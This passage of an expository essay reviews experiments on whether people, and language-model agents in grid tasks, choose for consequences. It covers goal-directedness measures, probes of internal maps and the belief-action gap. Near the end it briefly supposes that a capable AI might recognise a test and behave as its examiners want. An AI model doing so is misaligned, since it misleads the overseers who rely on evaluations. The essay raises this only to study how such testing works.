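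The reminder may also have had other effects, such as making people feel sorry for the other player or hinting at what the researchers hoped to see. Researchers in earlier studies also found that people tend to be more generous behind a veil of ignorance, and attributed this to the complexity of the task or the emotions it aroused. In their model, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe attribute the whole change to universalising, so the accuracy of their estimates of κ depends on that assumption.

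### Votes that change nothing

Voting allows a test much like the one with the envelopes. A vote is *pivotal* if it decides the result. Suppose a proposal would cost a voter €10 if it passed, but the voter thinks it is right and gets satisfaction worth €1 from voting for it. If the chance of being pivotal is p, a vote for the proposal costs €10 × p on average, so the voter supports it when p is below 10%. Someone who cares only about the result may also count the benefits to other people, but the expected cost and benefits are both proportional to p, so this person votes the same way at any chance above zero.

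*Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) cites two experiments that varied the chance that a person's vote would decide the result (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009; Feess, Kerzenmacher and Timofeyev, 2022). In both, people seemed to care about the vote itself as well as the result. But votes can also send a message. Chen and Schonger cite other research finding that people vote partly so they can tell others they did.

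Bénabou and colleagues went further and gave people a choice that could not affect whether a donation was made. They put participants in groups of six and set aside €15 for children with cancer. If any member chose to receive €2, the donation was cancelled. The sixth member chose last, knowing that somebody had already cancelled it. This person could either give €2 to a stranger outside the group or make the choice that would have protected the donation but now had no effect.

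Someone who cares only about consequences would choose €2 for a stranger over nothing for anyone, because it is the better result. Yet 32% chose the option that did nothing. Unlike the shredding test, this test can detect people who care only about duty, because they have to pass up a better result.

Most of them don't seem to have been confused. At the end of the session, 81% of all participants remembered that the donation had already been lost. In another version, the choice that fitted the principle also led to the better result, and nearly everyone made it. But self-image may have been a motive here too, since people may not have wanted to see themselves as someone who would choose the option that cancels donations to sick children.

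### Six dilemmas and 548 people

The group donation was one of six situations in which Bénabou and colleagues set results against a principle. All 548 participants faced all six.

| What people had to do for the better result | Refused |
|---|---|
| Give in to another participant's demand for €2, to raise a donation from €15 to €20 | 20% |
| Redirect a donation so that it would save three lives instead of one | 22% |
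| Give €2 to a stranger instead of making a choice that no longer mattered | 32% |
| Break a pointless rule about stopping at red lights on a screen, to keep more money | 37% |
| Tell a lie that cost another participant €2 and sent €15 to charity | 39% |
| Declare anonymously that they supported destroying the environment, to send €15 to charity | 44% |

The choice about saving lives was a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Participants chose whether to redirect a donation that paid for tuberculosis treatment in India. The researchers told some participants that their decision had a one-in-ten chance of being carried out, and others that it was hypothetical. Among those whose decision might be carried out, 24% refused to redirect the donation, compared with 21% of the others.

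This small difference doesn't fit well with the idea that people trade duty off against consequences. When a decision is certain to have no effect, only duty should matter, so people with mixed motives should refuse more often in the hypothetical version, but they didn't. Perhaps people answer a hypothetical question by imagining that it is real. In a separate check, Bénabou and colleagues let people choose between a life-saving donation and money for themselves, and the answers changed drastically when the choice could be real. The odds that a choice is real may matter mainly when doing the right thing requires people to give something up.

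People's choices in one situation also barely predicted their choices in the others. The largest correlation between any two situations was 0.19. By contrast, people who gave more to charity in an ordinary dictator game tended to be more generous in other games, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.65.

Just over 10% of participants chose the better result all six times. About 9% would have done so if everyone had chosen independently in each situation, at the rates in the table. Choosing the better result every time is therefore weak evidence that a participant cares only about consequences.

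Bénabou and colleagues conclude that which principle people follow depends on the situation and not on a stable type of person. That fits the data, but people may still have firm principles. Someone may refuse to lie whatever the results, and see nothing wrong with paying €2 to a person who demands it. These choices would look inconsistent only to a researcher who expected a single attitude to consequences to explain both.

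## How can one tell whether a trained AI system chooses for consequences?

Researchers can give an AI system the same choice thousands of times, change one fact between trials, and record what happens inside the system as it chooses. But they can't tell how it chooses just from seeing that it chooses well. For example, the two chess networks trained on Stockfish's scores could arrive at the same moves in different ways.

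### Goals and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat something as an agent when doing so helps them explain it. The paper compares two kinds of description. A *device* description gives the system's response to each input. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes the system mostly does whatever best achieves it.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as something with a goal, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The board game program AlphaGo contains a network that proposes moves. Describing that network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the device description, "heat when it's too cold", is about as long as the goal description, "keep the temperature near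 the setting".

To get a number, Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal probability at the start. Within each kind, every extra bit of length halves a description's weight. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried a simplified version on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were rules for choosing the next move from the last move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons but made some mistakes.

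| What the triangle did | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, 36 steps away | agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | device | 12 to 1 |

The method still classified the wandering trip to the blue balloon as an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. Neither kind of description predicted the random moves well, but the method has to select one of the two.

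Whether a system looks like an agent also depends on which goals the observer has listed. A triangle heading for an empty corner might look like a device, because the only goals listed were the four balloons. One triangle switched balloons halfway, and it looked like an agent only once the researchers considered agents that change goals.

Measuring length causes a further problem because a device can be any computer program, including one that consists of a general planner and a goal. So a device description never has to be longer than an agent description by more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty wouldn't count the time agent descriptions spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent unless goals also carry a heavier penalty.

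Even with the right penalties, the method only measures how well a goal summarises behaviour. AlphaGo's network can play well without searching ahead, and the method would score the two chess networks the same if they played the same games.

### Better than a random guess

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds on Dennett, but it scores each system instead of sorting systems into two kinds. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better you can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it acts at random.

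Real systems make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill. At each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that still achieves that much expected utility. For a single decision, this gives action a the probability

P_β(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(β × EU(b))

EU(a) is the action's expected utility, and the sum runs over all the options. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

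MEG = max_β E[log P_β(a)] − log(1/n)

Here n is the number of options, the logarithms are natural, and E is an average over what the system actually does. If the system makes several decisions, we add their terms before choosing β.

Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, with each equally common. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. With β = log 2, the odds of walking towards it are 2 to ½, or 4 to 1, so the prediction is also 80%. The score is

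0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69. β can be negative, which makes worse outcomes more likely, so the hypothesis that the mouse is trying to miss the cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. Missing the cheese every time is as unlikely to be an accident as getting it every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse's score a minus sign. The unsigned score seems better for the structural sense of "consequentialist", because a mouse can choose for consequences whether it wants to reach the cheese or avoid it.

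But a system that acts out of habit can sometimes get the same score as one that chooses for consequences. Suppose the cheese is always on the right, and a mouse always turns right without looking. It gets the cheese every time and scores 0.69. If the researchers put the cheese on each side equally often, the same mouse scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that the score applies only to the situations in which they measured it, and suggest combining it with deliberate changes to the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do.

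An optimal system can also score low because its goal is easy. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 18.9 when the goal covered four. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system is aiming at it.

The number of possible actions also limits the score. For one decision among n options, the score can't exceed log n, which is 0.69 for two options and 2.30 for ten. A mouse that finds the cheese behind one of ten doors 60% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong doors, scores 0.75. That is higher than the perfect mouse's score with two options, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

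Researchers also have to choose which outcomes the utility function may depend on. If it can depend on the system's own actions, every policy that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score, for the same reason that a made-up utility function fits the habitual walker. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model for goals about the text it outputs would reveal little. But if researchers leave out the outcome a system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

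### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. It did worse on larger grids and in mazes. But reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as "go right".

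Some grids had a locked door and a key. The model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. Then the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

Only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up about 2% of all moves. Some non-optimal moves would also have gone towards the key by chance. Another test avoids that problem by offering two equally short routes, one of which passes a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of those runs, though it finished slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71% against 76%).

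Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. That is plausible, but the model may instead have wrongly predicted that the key would be useful. In that case it was choosing for consequences but forecasting them badly, like the robot that always predicts its laser will change a hologram's colour.

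Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to separate habits from goal-directed actions. They train someone to do something for a reward, then make the reward worthless. A goal-directed action stops, while a habit continues. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes doing this with AI agents, either by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. This changes U in the formula, whereas making the ice reverse the mouse's steps changed P. In Arghal's grids, one could tell the model that the key does nothing and see whether it still makes detours. The paper also warns that such simple tasks have many solutions, so behaviour alone reveals little about how an agent solved them.

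Language models can also pick up patterns within a single task. *Technical Report* (2025) studies goal drift, in which an agent departs from the goal in its instructions. One experiment replaced the agent's earlier messages and actions with random strings. An agent that only continued the pattern would have produced more random text and failed to call its tools. The results suggested that copying earlier behaviour caused more of the drift than the length of the text did.

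### Looking inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to decode GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid, square by square, from its internal activity. The decoded maps were blurry, but they usually put the agent and the goal near their real positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model sometimes chose a sensible move based on a mistaken map. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a move can be right on the decoded map by chance.

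*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach by also estimating the model's preferences. It analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs of the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door.

Probes supplied q(s), the probability the model seemed to give to each state s, meaning its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate preferences, the researchers looked for values of states that would best explain the moves the model had made. They then calculated a *belief-action gap* for each move a:

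gap = max_b Σₛ q(s) × V(s, b) − Σₛ q(s) × V(s, a)

V(s, b) is the estimated value of the state that move b would lead to from s. The gap between the value of the best available move and the value of the move the model makes is 0 if the model picks the move with the highest expected value by its own estimated beliefs and preferences, and positive if another move would have been better. Measuring this gap is close to a direct test of the formula for consequentialist choice.

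Okcu and colleagues found an average gap of 0.467 when they made the model answer immediately and 0.268 when it wrote out its reasoning first. On positions left out of the probes' training data, the gap fell from 0.316 with immediate answers to 0.199 with written reasoning.

The estimates are too rough to show that reasoning made the model more consequentialist. The estimated preferences predicted only 29% of the immediate moves and 45% of the moves after reasoning, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. The researchers fitted these preferences separately for each condition, so part of the fall may come from a better fit. The probes also became less accurate after reasoning, identifying the model's exact square 13% of the time instead of 35%. Either the model was acting more consistently on vaguer beliefs, or the probes missed some of the information it had.

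In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Alexander's blue-minimising robot had the same fault. These are only three examples, and the model may have worked out that the way was blocked only when it was asked.

The researchers also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its choice typically settled about halfway through. Before that, in the decisions for which they also had reports of its beliefs, it changed its preferred move 682 times. In only 14 of those changes, at least one of its six answers about the current position switched between right and wrong. The model could still be choosing by consequences, since a person looking at a map can change routes after noticing where a path leads, without learning anything new about where they are.

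The model's written reasoning strongly affected its move. When Okcu and colleagues gave it part of its reasoning from a different position, it assigned a probability of 60–67% to the move that went with that reasoning and 13–17% to its original move. Adding one sentence that endorsed its second choice usually made it switch, although less often when it was already confident. Attempts to steer it by adjusting its internal activity mostly failed.

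So the model seems to have weighed consequences, if it did so at all, largely in the written reasoning, and then followed the conclusion in the final step. It may still count as choosing for consequences, since people also work things out on paper and then follow the result. But a person who found someone else's directions in their notebook would probably notice that the directions started from the wrong place.

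### Changing the decisive fact

If an action depends on a fact, changing the fact should change the action. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tests this by giving language models situations in which one fact, such as a reason, a corrected memory or a prohibition, determines which action on a short list is right. The model should change its action when that fact changes, but not when irrelevant details do.

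Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, was 99.8% accurate when the decisive fact was present and 3.7% accurate when Jia removed it. A separate experiment used 1,440 answers from two other models, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max.

| What the model saw | gpt-5.4-mini correct | qwen3-max correct |
|---|---|---|
| The full situation | 100% | 100% |
| Only the decisive fact | 100% | 100% |
| Only how common each action was | 20.8% | 20.8% |
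| Only surface details | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| A decisive fact from another case | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The last row is low because the models often acted on the fact from the wrong case. This happened 96% of the time with gpt-5.4-mini and 53% with qwen3-max.

These results show that the models' actions depended on the decisive fact, but not that the models considered the actions' consequences. When Jia showed the models only that fact, the fact included the code for the correct action, so they could copy it. A thermostat would also pass this kind of test, because its signal changes with the temperature but not with the colour of the wallpaper. Jia claims only that the models' actions follow the facts that the experimenter changes, and doesn't claim to have identified how the models reason.

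The measure may still be useful for judging reliability. Jia gave six models 300 real reports of software bugs and asked which files needed fixing. Predictions based on other information about the models and reports, including the models' confidence, ranked a success above a failure about 87% of the time, and adding Jia's measure raised this to 93.5%. But finding the right file doesn't show that a model forecast what a change would do, because it could instead have recognised a familiar kind of bug.

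### Newer models

The exact figures probably won't carry over to newer models. Both grid studies used GPT-OSS-20B, which is much weaker than the best models of 2026, and a stronger model might ignore the key or keep a more accurate map. But when Arghal and colleagues hid squares until the model came near them, both GPT-OSS-20B and the more advanced GPT-5.1-Thinking often retraced their steps needlessly. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on few problems of this kind, so later training could remove the fault.

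The methods should stay useful longer than the figures, but some will become harder to apply. Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders usually don't have for the leading commercial models. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, and a result such as 75% of non-optimal moves means little when there are hardly any of those moves. A capable system might even recognise a test and behave as its examiners want because of what would happen afterwards. It would then be choosing for consequences, but the examiners would be wrong about which ones.

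A better test for a strong model would make a familiar association conflict with a newly announced consequence. For example, researchers could tell the model that picking up a key in this grid permanently locks the exit, then put the key on the shortest route. A model that predicts the result should take the longer route on its first attempt. To check that it wasn't just following a warning about keys, they could reverse the rule, or leave the key harmless and make an unfamiliar object lock the exit, without stating which route to take.
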